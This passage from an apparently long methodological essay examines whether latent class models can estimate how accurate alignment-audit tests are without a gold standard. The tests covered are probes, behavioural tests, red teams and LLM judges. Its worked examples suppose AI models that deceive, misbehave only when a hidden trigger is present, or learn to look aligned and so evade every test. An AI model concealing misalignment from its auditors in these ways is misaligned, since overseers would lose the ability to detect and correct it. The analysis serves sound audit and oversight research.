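The model's prevalence estimate was 54%, but the true figure was 42%. All six accuracy estimates were too high. Calculated from the published counts, the covariance of every pair of tests is between 0.07 and 0.11 among both the impaired and the unimpaired, which is larger than the 0.06 in the worked example.

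The results for individual subjects were no better. The model estimated a 99% probability of impairment for the 207 people who were positive on all three tests, but only 63% of them were impaired. For the 162 who were negative on all three, it estimated a probability below 1%, which would mean one or two impaired people, but 38 (23%) were impaired.

A simple rule based on the fitted probabilities is to call a person impaired if at least two of the three tests are positive. If the estimates were right, this rule would have a false-positive rate of about 9% and miss about 7% of impaired people. Pepe and Janes found that its actual false-positive rate was 42% and that it missed 30% of impaired people.

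Treating one test as the truth, the crude method that latent class models are supposed to improve on, gives more accurate estimates here. With test 2 as the reference, test 1 has an apparent sensitivity of 0.75 and an apparent specificity of 0.70, both closer to the true values than the latent class estimates. The same holds for all three tests, whichever of the other two serves as the reference. As in the typhoid example, the biases from the faulty reference and from the shared errors partly cancel, whereas the latent class model removes only the bias from the faulty reference.

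Keddie and colleagues conclude from their simulations that assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, even when the assumption is false. The hearing data, which came from weak tests with strongly shared errors, are an exception. We don't know whether alignment tests are more like those tests or the ones in the simulations.

With the true status of each subject, Pepe and Janes could test the independence assumption directly, and the data rejected it overwhelmingly.

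### Three ways to model the dependence

If the tests share errors, researchers have three main ways to account for this in the statistical model.

The most direct is to add a covariance as an extra unknown. Among misaligned cases, with a covariance of c between the probe and the behavioural test, the four combinations of their results have these probabilities:

Both positive: Se_P × Se_B + c

Only the probe positive: Se_P × (1 − Se_B) − c

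Only the behavioural test positive: (1 − Se_P) × Se_B − c

Both negative: (1 − Se_P) × (1 − Se_B) + c

The limit on a positive covariance is

c ≤ min(Se_P, Se_B) − Se_P × Se_B.

A second covariance can do the same for specificity among aligned cases. The covariances are easy to interpret, but their limits become complicated with more than two tests, and the software has to reject any combination of values that would make a probability negative.

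Random effects describe the cause of the dependence instead. Each case i gets an unobserved score s_i, drawn from a standard normal distribution, which could stand for how blatant the misalignment is. The sensitivity of test j then varies from case to case:

Se_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_j + β_j × s_i)))

The number α_j sets the test's sensitivity for a typical case, and β_j sets how strongly the score affects the test's result. If β_j is zero for every test, the errors are independent. In the simulations by Keddie and colleagues, the typical sensitivity was 0.65 and β was 1, so the middle half of the cases had sensitivities between 0.48 and 0.78. By a rough calculation, any two tests then have a correlation of about 0.17 among cases with the disease, about half the correlation in the worked example.

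A random effect suits an audit in which one thing, such as the strength of the behaviour, affects several tests, but it suits other patterns less well. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four tests that form two separate pairs, each with its own shared errors. A single random effect can't represent that, and adding more makes the model slow to fit.

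Okkaoglu and her or his co-workers therefore examined log-linear interactions, which give each pattern of results a weight μ:

log μ = Σ λ_j × y_j + Σ λ_jl × y_j × y_l

Here y_j is 1 if test j is positive and 0 if it is negative, and the second sum runs over pairs of tests. Each class has its own set of λ's. A pattern's probability is its weight divided by the total weight in its class, so the probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 within each class. The interaction λ_jl is the logarithm of an odds ratio. In the worked example, the odds ratio for the probe and the behavioural test among misaligned cases is (0.54 × 0.14) / (0.26 × 0.06) = 4.8, and its logarithm is 1.58. Once a test has interactions, its sensitivity is no longer a single parameter, so the auditor has to calculate it by adding up the probabilities of all the patterns in which the test is positive.

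All three methods need more frequencies than an audit with three tests can supply, since the model with independent errors already uses all of them. A fourth test leaves six spare frequencies, but each of the six pairs of tests could have a covariance in each class, for a total of 12. With five tests, there are 20 spare frequencies and 20 possible covariances. Estimating all 20 would leave no frequencies for checking the fit, and would still ignore any dependence that involves three tests at once.

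So the auditor has to decide which tests depend on each other and set the remaining covariances to zero.

### Finding out which tests depend on each other

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that with a small number of tests, latent class models with different dependence structures can fit the same results about equally well. Comparing their likelihoods then doesn't reveal which is right, and a wrong choice can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. According to Pepe and Janes, when Albert and Dodd fitted several dependence models to one dataset, the accuracy estimates varied widely.

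Researchers often instead fit a statistical model that assumes independent errors, look for pairs of tests that agree more than the model predicts, and add a dependence term for those pairs. They usually find these pairs with a residual correlation plot, which shows each pair's observed correlation minus the fitted one.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested this procedure on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had four tests, and only tests 1 and 2 had correlated errors, among people with the disease. The plots flagged this correct pair in 12.1% of the datasets and flagged tests 3 and 4, whose errors were independent, in 64.9%. Two standard chi-squared statistics each flagged the correct pair in 10.3%. The plots did worse when the true correlation was stronger, flagging the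 correct pair 9.2% of the time, compared with 15.3% at the weaker of the two correlations.

The plot correctly shows where the model fits badly, but the poor fit can appear in tests other than the ones that share errors. In one setting, every test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and half of the people had the disease. Without shared errors, any two tests would agree on 82% of people. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The fitted model came close to that figure, at 86%, by overestimating the accuracy of both tests. Compensating for this distorted its other estimates, and it predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree on only 79% of people, when they agreed on 82%.

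If an audit used four tests, and the probe and behavioural test shared errors, the auditor would often suspect that the other two did instead. The auditor might then add a covariance for the wrong pair, improve the fit, and become more confident in estimates that were still biased.

The procedure did work in a few settings, where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the pair that shared errors and so determined the classes. But in those settings the model that assumes independent errors had already given nearly unbiased estimates.

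The plots were more useful as a general warning. They showed at least one misfit in 74.3% of the datasets, though in only 58.5% of those with 500 cases. An auditor who saw no misfit with 500 cases would therefore have only weak evidence that the statistical model was correct. The 95% intervals for the sensitivities of the two dependent tests contained the true values only about 18% of the time. This fell to about 5% with 5,000 cases, because more data narrowed the intervals without moving them towards the true values.

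The biases had the same pattern as in the worked example. The model typically overestimated the sensitivities of the tests that shared errors, by a median of 0.094, and underestimated both the prevalence and the other two tests' specificities.

Another approach is to include every possible interaction and use shrinkage priors, which are meant to remove the unnecessary ones by pulling each interaction towards zero unless the data strongly support it. In 2026, Okkaoglu and colleagues tried three such priors on simulated data modelled on real studies of HIV, visceral leishmaniasis and childhood tuberculosis, and on a harder design in which four of five tests shared errors in both classes.

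The priors did well when only people with the disease had shared errors and the model allowed interactions only in that group. The algorithm converged, or settled on a stable answer, in 99.5% of fits, and in the tuberculosis data the biases were close to those of a model given the correct interactions. In the harder design, where the model allowed interactions in both classes, only 78.0% of fits converged. With 5,000 cases, the convergence rate was between 43% and 59%, depending on the prior. The fits that converged were more biased than the correct model but less biased than the model that assumed independent errors.

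An auditor would probably face the harder design, since role-play can cause shared false alarms and subtle misalignment can cause shared misses. Even including the correct interactions in the statistical model may not remove all bias. In the tuberculosis simulations with 2,000 cases, the model that had generated the data still overestimated the sensitivity of culture by 0.072 on average, though this bias shrank with a larger sample.

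The results were more encouraging in the HIV simulations, where the model that assumes independent errors fitted the data badly but still gave unbiased estimates. Two of the four HIV tests had sensitivities above 0.99, which probably left little doubt about who was infected. Accurate tests can make up for shared errors in other tests, but an auditor who had a test that accurate would have little need for the latent class model.

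### When the structure is known in advance

Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests to study what happens when researchers know which tests might share errors. Four resembled blood tests for antibodies, which work in similar ways. The fifth resembled a laboratory culture, and its errors were independent of the others'.

When the antibody tests shared errors among infected people and the model did not account for this, the 95% intervals for their sensitivities contained the true value in about 80% of simulations. The model also underestimated the culture test's specificity, which was 0.99, and the intervals for it contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. As with the red team in the worked example, errors shared by the other tests made a test that shared none look less accurate than it was. When the model allowed for the dependence, both percentages rose to at least 95%.

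When the errors were independent, including a random effect for dependence among infected people reduced efficiency by at most 2%. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend including one even when researchers are unsure whether they need it. The most general model, which allowed for dependence among both infected and uninfected people, gave noticeably less precise estimates for the culture test, and between 3% and 13% of its fits had convergence problems.

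They also reanalysed results from 320 feverish patients in Thailand who had taken five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The estimated sensitivity of culture was 61% if all test errors were independent, 60% if errors were dependent in infected patients only, 74% if they were dependent in uninfected patients only, and 67% if they were dependent in both groups. Under the same four assumptions, in that order, the estimated specificity of ELISA, an antibody test, was 97%, 97%, 88% and 95%. The model with dependence in both groups predicted new data best, but the models with dependence in only one group did almost as well, so the choice between 60% and 74% depended on a small difference in fit.

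An alignment audit could copy this design, with several probes trained on different data in place of the antibody tests and red-teaming in place of culture. The auditor would assume that the probes share errors with one another but not with the red team. This is only believable if the red-teamers don't see the probes' results, and even then both may miss a subtle case. Culture had another advantage in the melioidosis study because the researchers were willing to assume it never gave a false positive.

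### Language models as judges

No published study seems to have measured how much the errors of interpretability, behavioural and red-team tests overlap. The nearest evidence is about language models that judge text, and it is directly relevant to any test that uses one for scoring.

An auditor with too few tests cannot get more by running the same judge several times and treating each run as a separate test. Zhang and Martinez (2025) show why in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They asked seven open models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, whether responses to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. Humans had already labelled the responses. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, which made 52,500 judgements.

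A judge that was wrong about an item once was usually wrong about it again. The correlation between repeated judgements of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong responses. By the formula for clustered samples, ten judgements therefore carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the judge with the highest correlation under the benchmark's standard prompt, going from ten judgements to twenty would raise the equivalent number of independent judgements only from 1.116 to 1.123.

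Zhang and Martinez then fitted a latent class model that treated the repeated judgements as independent. It underestimated the judge's total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. Its 95% interval for the rate of wrongly accepted responses never contained the figure calculated from the human labels. The judges tended to accept an item all ten times or not at all, and under the assumption of independence this consistency looked like accuracy.

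Their remedy is the beta-binomial model, which resembles a random effect. Each item has its own probability of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on the item's true status. If a judge gives N verdicts on an item, k of them positive, then

k ~ π × BetaBin(N, Se × s, (1 − Se) × s) + (1 − π) × BetaBin(N, (1 − Sp) × s, Sp × s), with s = (1 − ρ) / ρ.

The only new unknown is ρ, the correlation between two judgements of the same item. Adding it to the independent version raises the minimum number of judgements per item from three to five.

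On the balanced data, the new intervals contained the true rate of wrong acceptances in 90% of settings, but they were about 12 times as wide. The point estimates were still unreliable when the correlation was high. In simulations with ten judgements per item and a true total error rate of 0.25, the model underestimated the error rate by 0.10 at a correlation of 0.75 and by 0.19 at 0.90. Several of the real judges had correlations in that range.

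The study also found real judges that accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones. This happened in seven of the 42 settings, all on the harder part of the benchmark with the reference answer withheld. The latent class model assumes that judges accept right responses more often than wrong ones, so it ranked the items in the wrong order. An auditor who uses a judge on questions too hard for it could run into the same problem.

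Using several different judges helps, but their errors are not independent either. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, attribute shared errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. They use the Ising model, which physicists use to describe interacting magnets and which has the same formula as the log-linear model above. It has a term for each judge's tendency to vote yes and a term for each pair's tendency to vote the same way.

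They show that shared errors can make a method that assumes independence give wrong answers, even when it uses every judge's exact error rates. In one of their examples with three judges, such a method assigns almost all the probability to the wrong answer. In another, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth is, but the judges tend to vote alike on positive items and not on negative ones. Assuming independence makes their votes useless, however many judges there are, but a method that measures how strongly the judges agree makes almost no mistakes once there are enough of them.

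Balasubramanian and colleagues also combined the votes of six models, including two Claude models and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks with human or otherwise known labels. They used the labels only for scoring, not for fitting.

| Task | Interactions differ by class | Same interactions in both classes | Weighted vote, independent errors | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
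| Toxicity of a comment | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy of a news summary | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The gains of seven or eight percentage points over the weighted vote suggest that the judges' shared errors were large enough to matter. Allowing the interactions to differ by class improved accuracy on every task, which fits the view that judges share misses and false alarms to different degrees. However, the table measures how often the combined verdict was right, and doesn't show that the models recovered the figures an auditor would want, each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

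The researchers advise checking for residual correlations among judges before choosing a more complex model. Simulations of residual correlation plots suggest that this check could reveal that some judges share errors but would be a poor guide to which ones.

### Whether to use the method at all

Pepe and Janes advise strongly against latent class analysis when only three tests are available, because the estimates have no merit if the tests' errors are dependent, and researchers can't tell from the data whether they are. They expect a similar problem with more tests, since some untestable assumption always remains. They conclude that "one cannot endorse the results of latent class analysis as being scientific". Keddie and colleagues are far more willing to use the method, provided researchers allow for dependence by default.

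The two groups disagree partly because they consider different situations. Keddie and colleagues had five tests, knew that one was independent, and knew which of the others might share errors. An auditor with a probe, a behavioural test and a red team can't follow Keddie and colleagues' advice without outside information. For that audit, Pepe and Janes seem to be right that a single set of estimates from the three-test model would be more misleading than useful, especially as its errors tend to make the tests look more accurate than they are.

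There is a reasonable case for using the method with five or more tests. The auditor would have to choose the dependence structure before seeing the results, based on how the tests work, and then report the estimates under several plausible structures. For the melioidosis data, the reported sensitivity of culture would have been between 60% and 74%, before counting sampling error. Pepe and Janes would object that the truth might lie outside this range, because nobody can list every structure. They would be right, but the range would at least show readers how much the estimate depends on the assumed structure.

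An auditor can also remove some of the dependence before collecting any data. Besides blinding the red team to the probe's scores, they can have different models or people score the behavioural transcripts and the red-team transcripts. The probe can read activations from prompts that the behavioural test doesn't use, as long as both sets of prompts concern the same case. Dependence caused by the strength of the behaviour is harder to remove, because a subtle case is hard for every test to detect. Zhang and Martinez asked the judges to rate the difficulty of each item, hoping this would explain the repeated errors. For four of the six judges they could compare, the ratings accounted for less than 15% of the excess variation.

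## What the estimated class stands for

Even if an auditor removed every shared error from the tests, a latent class model fitted to the results would only divide the cases into two groups that tend to get different test results. The auditor would need a separate justification for calling one of those groups "misaligned".

Someone who concludes that a probe catches 80% of misaligned cases is relying on an argument like this:

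1. Two groups of cases, within which the tests err independently, explain how often each pattern of results occurred.
2. The groups differ in one property, and all the tests respond to it.
3. Every misaligned case has that property, and no aligned case does.
4. Therefore the estimated sensitivities are the rates at which the tests detect misalignment.

The counts of test results are evidence about only the first of these claims. The auditor has to know how the tests work to say which property separates the groups.

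### What each test responds to

In diagnostic research, a test's measurand is what the test physically responds to, which may differ from the target condition. A probe responds to a pattern of activations that accompanied deception in its training examples. A behavioural test responds to what the AI model does in the scenarios the auditor wrote, and red-teaming responds to what one kind of attacker can bring out within a fixed budget. An AI model that will deceive only after its release might show none of these signs during an audit, while a model without the target condition might show all of them when playing a spy in a story.

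Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic test evaluation*, note that latent class estimates are always relative to an implicit class, which depends on the tests and populations in the study. Published studies often leave it unclear whether that class matches the target condition. In their example, researchers test faeces for a parasite infection by counting eggs and looking for the parasite's DNA. Both results depend on adult worms in the gut, so the estimated class is "has adult worms". A patient with only immature parasites would count as negative, although the target condition is infection.

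Even when the target condition is clear, a test may detect only part of it. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, treat sensitivity as the share of a disease's spectrum that lies above a test's threshold. They imagine a cheap swab test with a fixed threshold, which detects only fairly large amounts of the bacterium in the airways. Of the tuberculosis cases that sputum culture can detect, the swab would find 33% in the general population, 55% among people with a cough, and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms. Its sensitivity in this last group would be 80% if the reference standard were instead Xpert, a molecular test that misses some infections that culture finds.

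### Diagrams with more than one hidden variable

Denwood and colleagues recommend finding the implicit class by drawing a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The target condition goes at the top, the processes it sets off below it, and the test results at the bottom. *Using Directed Acyclic Graphs to Illustrate Common Biases in Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Lu and Dendukuri, 2026) uses such diagrams to explain how accuracy studies become biased.

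Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Improving interpretation of latent class models for diagnostic tests*, build the statistical model from the diagram. They argue that two classes, one with the target condition and one without, are too simple when any of the tests measures something other than that condition. Their diagram therefore includes the target condition, what each test measures (its measurand), the test results, and any relevant observed patient characteristics. It shows which tests depend on one another and helps researchers decide how many latent classes there are and what to call them. In their simulations, ignoring a measurand that differs from the target condition can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence.

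They also reanalyse two datasets from earlier latent class studies, one on tuberculosis in children and the other on leptospirosis, a bacterial infection. Measurands matter for both diseases because the tests detect different things. For tuberculosis, sputum culture detects live bacteria in the airways, a chest X-ray shows damage, and a skin test detects immune memory of an infection that may never have made the child ill. With leptospirosis, a patient may have the bacterium's DNA in the blood before there are enough antibodies for an antibody test to detect.

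Keddie's doctoral thesis (2024) describes an earlier model of this kind that Dendukuri used. Two of its four tests measured the disease itself, and the other two measured a separate hidden variable that was a proxy for the disease. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) covers a more general form, in which each latent class is a combination of several attributes, so two yes-or-no attributes give four classes.

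To see how the likelihood changes, take an audit where the target condition D is a disposition to deceive. Let A mean that auditors can get the AI model to act deceptively. The behavioural test and the red team respond to A. We will generously assume that the probe responds to D itself. The probability of a set of results t is then

P(t) = Σ_d Σ_a P(D = d) × P(A = a | D = d) × P(t_P | D = d) × P(t_B | A = a) × P(t_R | A = a).

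The usual likelihood adds up two terms for each pattern of results, and this one adds up four. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 cases have the disposition. The auditors can get deceptive acts from 1,800 of these, and from 200 of the other 7,000, perhaps through role-play. The probe has its usual accuracy for the disposition, and the other two tests have their usual accuracy for the acts. If the auditors fit the ordinary two-class model, they get the following results.

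| Quantity | True value for the disposition | Two-class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probe sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Probe specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Behavioural test sensitivity | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural test specificity | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Red-team sensitivity | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Red-team specificity | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The fitted model reproduces all eight counts exactly, but its positive class is "acts deceptively under test", because two of the three tests respond to that. The probe appears to raise 1,640 false alarms, but in 960 of these it has correctly detected a disposition that the other tests could not bring out. An auditor who trusted the estimates might retrain the probe to agree with the behavioural test and so spoil the only test that responds to the target condition.

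Fitting the larger model would avoid this, but it has nine unknowns, and three tests supply only seven frequencies. Adding a second test of the disposition would give 15 frequencies for 11 unknowns, which is generally enough. That test would have to measure the same thing as the probe without sharing its errors. The likelihood would also have the same form with D and A swapped, so the auditor would have to rely on the diagram to tell which hidden variable is the disposition.

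Parasitologists can draw their diagram because they know how worms produce eggs. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a disposition to deceive would show up in an AI model's activations, so an auditor's diagram would be largely conjecture. Drawing it would still be useful, because the auditor would at least have to state that conjecture.

### Degrees of misalignment

Misalignment may also come in degrees, in which case no set of yes-or-no classes fits it well. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, use a grade of membership model, in which a person can belong partly to the diseased class and partly to the healthy one. If g is the person's grade of membership in the diseased class, the probability of a positive result on test j is

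g × λ_1j + (1 − g) × λ_2j,

where λ_1j and λ_2j are the probabilities for people who belong wholly to one class or the other. With the probe's usual figures of 0.80 and 0.10, a case halfway between the classes would test positive 45% of the time. Erosheva and Joutard add two groups whose status is beyond doubt, one positive on every test and one negative on every test.

They applied this version to 4,583 women who had taken six tests for chlamydia. It placed about 92% of the women in the clearly healthy group and 2% in the clearly infected group, and gave about 7% a grade of membership. Across the five statistical models they compared, the estimated sensitivity of one immunoassay ranged from 0.64 to 0.76, while the estimated specificity of every test was above 0.99. They recommend trying several model structures whenever the true one is unknown.

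Their simulations suggest that choosing the right structure may not be enough. In one, they used the graded model to generate results for 4,000 people, with the tests' true sensitivity set at 0.90. The four statistical models they fitted gave estimates between 0.77 and 0.87, and even the graded model's estimate was 0.86.

Giorgi and Wallin (2026), in *A flexible class of latent variable models*, likewise replace the usual two groups in antibody data with a continuous scale. In an audit, a scale might suit conduct such as flattery better than two classes. But the scale would still measure whatever the tests respond to, so a misaligned case that showed no sign of misalignment would score at the bottom.

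### When a latent class model overstates accuracy

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, considers cases where the latent class differs from the true class. He uses a result by the psychologist John Uebersax to show that the latent class error rates cannot be higher than the true ones if two conditions hold. First, each test must distinguish the latent classes at least as well as chance. Second, once we know a case's latent class, its true status must not help predict its test results.

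The reason is simple. Let s be the share of truly misaligned cases that fall in the positive latent class. Under Spencer's second condition,

True Se = s × (estimated Se) + (1 − s) × (1 − estimated Sp).

A test's true sensitivity is an average of its positive rates in the two latent classes. The estimated sensitivity is the higher of those rates, so the true sensitivity can't exceed it. By the same argument, the true false-positive rate can't be lower than the estimated one.

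Spencer illustrates the problem with a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked them in three ways whether they had received bad grades, and checked the answers against the registrar's records of who had received a D or an F. The estimated miss rates for the first and third questions were 2.1% and 1.2%, but the true rates were 26.2% and 25.0%. For the second question, the estimated rate was 45.1% and the true rate was 59.0%. The estimated false-positive rates were all close to the true ones. Presumably many of the graduates with bad grades had forgotten them or preferred not to mention them, and said no however the question was worded. The statistical model would then have put them in the same class as the graduates with good records.

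In criminal trials, it isn't obvious how to define the true class. If a defendant committed the crime but the prosecution did not prove it, the correct verdict could be "guilty" on the facts or "not guilty" in law. Spencer fitted a latent class model to 271 trials in which the judge also recorded the verdict they would have given. The model estimated that juries convicted 25% of the defendants in its "not guilty" class. Extending his argument, Spencer thinks this estimate of wrongful convictions is, if anything, too low under either definition of a correct verdict. An auditor could use the same reasoning without first settling on a definition of misalignment.

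Spencer's second condition can fail, as it did in the earlier example of shared errors. The fitted model had moved some misaligned cases into its aligned class, and the red team still found 70% of them, so the red team's specificity looked lower than it was. The estimated sensitivity was also too low in Erosheva and Joutard's simulation, probably because some healthy people tested positive several times and the fitted models classed them as diseased.

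Spencer divides the total error in an estimate into sampling error, errors from a faulty model or sample, and "invalidity", the gap between the latent class and the true class. A larger sample reduces sampling error, and a better model of dependence can reduce the second kind of error, but neither would reduce invalidity.

### Misaligned cases that look aligned

The invented audit can show how large the invalidity could be. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 cases are misaligned instead of 2,000. Half of these 4,000 test positive at the usual rates, and the other half are indistinguishable from aligned cases on all three tests. The second half might be models that misbehave only in response to a trigger that is absent from the scenarios and that the red team never finds. If such a model does no reasoning about deception when the trigger is absent, the probe has nothing to detect either.

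| Probe | Behavioural test | Red team | Cases | Misaligned, detectable | Misaligned, looks aligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 676 | 672 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 324 | 288 | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 524 | 448 | 19 | 57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 876 | 192 | 171 | 513 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 204 | 168 | 9 | 27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 396 | 72 | 81 | 243 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 796 | 112 | 171 | 513 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,204 | 48 | 1,539 | 4,617 |

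The "Cases" column is identical to the one in the original audit, so the fitted model gives the same estimates, including a prevalence of 20% and a sensitivity of 0.80 for the probe. The true prevalence is 40%. The probe flags 1,600 of the detectable cases and 200 of the hidden ones, so its true sensitivity is 1,800 / 4,000 = 0.45. The 200 flags would be false alarms if those models were aligned. The behavioural test's true sensitivity is 0.325, not the estimated 0.60, and the red team's is 0.40, not the estimated 0.70. The estimates of all three specificities are correct.

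The fitted model gives a 0.8% chance of misalignment for a case that passes every test. The true figure is (48 + 1,539) / 6,204, or 26%.

Nothing is special about 2,000 hidden cases. Every row in the next table produces the same eight counts.

| Misaligned cases that look aligned | True prevalence | Probe's true sensitivity | Misaligned share of cases that pass every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.8% |
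| 1,000 | 30% | 0.57 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 0.45 | 26% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 0.33 | 50% |

The class labelled misaligned can also include aligned cases. If 500 of its 2,000 cases were harmless role-play that set off the tests as often as real misalignment does, about a quarter of the cases positive on all three tests would be aligned. The fitted model would still assign every case positive on all three a 99% chance of misalignment.

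### Which new evidence could reveal the hidden cases

Testing more cases of the same kind would not help, because each pattern of results has the same probability whether there are 2,000 hidden cases or none. An auditor who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still think so after testing a million cases.

More tests with the same blind spot would not help either. Suppose a fourth test flags 90% of the detectable cases and 5% of all the others, whether hidden or aligned. The auditor now has six spare frequencies for checking the fit, and the two-class model passes. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes also fitting the model to different sets of three or more measurements and comparing the estimates. Here, all four sets of three tests give a prevalence of 20%. The paper warns that such agreement doesn't prove that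 the errors are independent. In this example the errors are independent within each of the model's two classes, but the estimates are still wrong about misalignment. For a case that passes all four tests, the estimated chance of misalignment falls to 0.08%, while the true chance is still 25%.

The auditor needs a test that responds differently to hidden cases and aligned ones. Doctors face a similar problem with tuberculosis outside the lungs. Sputum tests often miss it even when repeated, but Kendall and colleagues note that a urine test can detect components of the bacterium that come from elsewhere in the body.

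Adding only one test that can detect hidden misalignment may not be enough. Suppose the new test flags 70% of misaligned cases, hidden or not, and 5% of aligned ones. It flags 1,700 of the 8,000 cases that look aligned on the older tests. Within that group, its results are unrelated to those of the older tests, so the two-class model still fits perfectly. But the new test's specificity appears to be 0.79 instead of the true 0.95, and the auditor might discard it for raising too many false alarms.

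Two such tests would expose the problem if their errors were independent. Both new tests would be positive on about 789 of the 6,204 cases that pass the three older tests, compared with about 300 if the group that looks aligned were all of one kind. Two classes would no longer fit the counts, so the auditor would have to add a third. The auditor would still need a reason to call the third class misaligned, since a kind of role-play that set off both new tests would produce a similar excess.

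A single new test could be enough if the auditor knew from other evidence that it almost never gave false positives. If it detected 70% of misaligned cases, it would be positive on about 1,110 of the 6,204, so at least 18% of the cases that passed every older test would be misaligned. Records of serious misconduct in real use might be such a test, provided the misconduct was unambiguous and the target condition included it.

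### What estimates of detectable misalignment are good for

A defender of latent class models can reply that the estimates are accurate for the misalignment these tests can detect. That is true in the counterexample, where the probe catches 80% of the 2,000 detectable cases.

Estimates like these can help an auditor choose between tests. The probe catches more of the detectable cases than the behavioural test does, and adding it to the other two tests would still prevent the same number of mistakes about those cases. In the counterexample, the probe is also the most sensitive of the three for misalignment as a whole, although this ranking might change if some tests could detect part of the hidden group.

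The estimates can also show that a test is inadequate. Under Spencer's conditions, the true sensitivity is at most the estimated sensitivity. If a developer needs a probe that catches 90% of misaligned cases and the estimate is 80%, the probe is inadequate however many hidden cases there are. Likewise, the true prevalence is at least the estimated prevalence, but only if every case in the positive class is misaligned.

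The estimates are much less useful for judging whether training has worked. If the estimated prevalence among 10,000 cases falls from 20% to 5%, the 1,500 cases that left the positive class may have become aligned or may only have learned to look aligned. The sandbox results are ambiguous in the same way.

The estimates also can't show that a case is safe if it passes every test. Kendall and colleagues argue that a tuberculosis test should be judged by which patients it detects as well as how many. A swab that misses two thirds of infections may still be valuable for limiting transmission, because the people it detects tend to have the most bacteria in their airways and are therefore likely to be the most infectious. Auditors can't assume that the AI models they miss are also the less dangerous ones, because a model that can hide its misalignment from a probe, a behavioural test and a red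 team is probably more dangerous than one that can't.

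## Conclusions that do not assume independent errors

The eight counts in the invented audit fit a prevalence of 20%, 30%, 40% or 60% equally well, depending on how many misaligned cases look aligned. The auditor can report the whole range of values that the data allow under a few stated assumptions, an approach economists call partial identification.

Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, calculated a range for the share of people in Illinois who had caught the virus. By 6 April, only about 0.5% of the population had taken a test, so without assumptions about everyone else the infection rate could have been almost anything. They assumed that positive results were always right, that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative were infected, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. This put the infection rate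 between 0.1% and 51.7%. Even a range this wide can be informative. A similar calculation for Italy showed that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

The more usual approach is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers repeat an estimate under several strong assumptions. Manski and Molinari object that often none of those assumptions is realistic. Their objection would also apply to the four estimates of culture's sensitivity in the melioidosis study, each of which assumed a particular form of dependence. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes Manski's general principle that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained".

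### What the counts allow on their own

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, the economists Chen, Rambachan and Tamer apply this approach to groups of language models that label text. They allow the models' errors to depend on one another in any way. Without further assumptions, the labels are then consistent with any prevalence from 0 to 1.

Suppose that, in the invented audit, each pattern of results is as common among misaligned cases as among aligned ones. In both groups, 6.76% of cases are positive on all three tests, 3.24% are positive on only the probe and the behavioural test, and so on. These rates match the audit's eight counts at any prevalence of misalignment. All three tests would then be useless, but the counts can't rule this out, because shared errors could explain all the agreement between the tests.

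Assuming that misaligned cases test positive more often than aligned ones doesn't help here, although a similar assumption was enough earlier to choose between the two mirror solutions. If "more often" means "at least as often", equal rates satisfy the assumption. If it means "strictly more often", the difference can be arbitrarily small, and any prevalence strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible.

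A larger sample doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues prove that if a method's interval for the prevalence contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the truth is, then the method must report the entire range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

### Adding limits on accuracy

The range becomes narrower if the auditor can set limits on a test's accuracy. Suppose the auditor knows that a test's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, perhaps from trying it on models of known status. If the test flags a share w of the cases, then

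(w + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ w / a,

with any value below 0 or above 1 cut off. The proof starts from the share of cases that test positive, w = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp):

- False alarms can't be negative, so w ≥ π × Se ≥ aπ, which gives π ≤ w / a.
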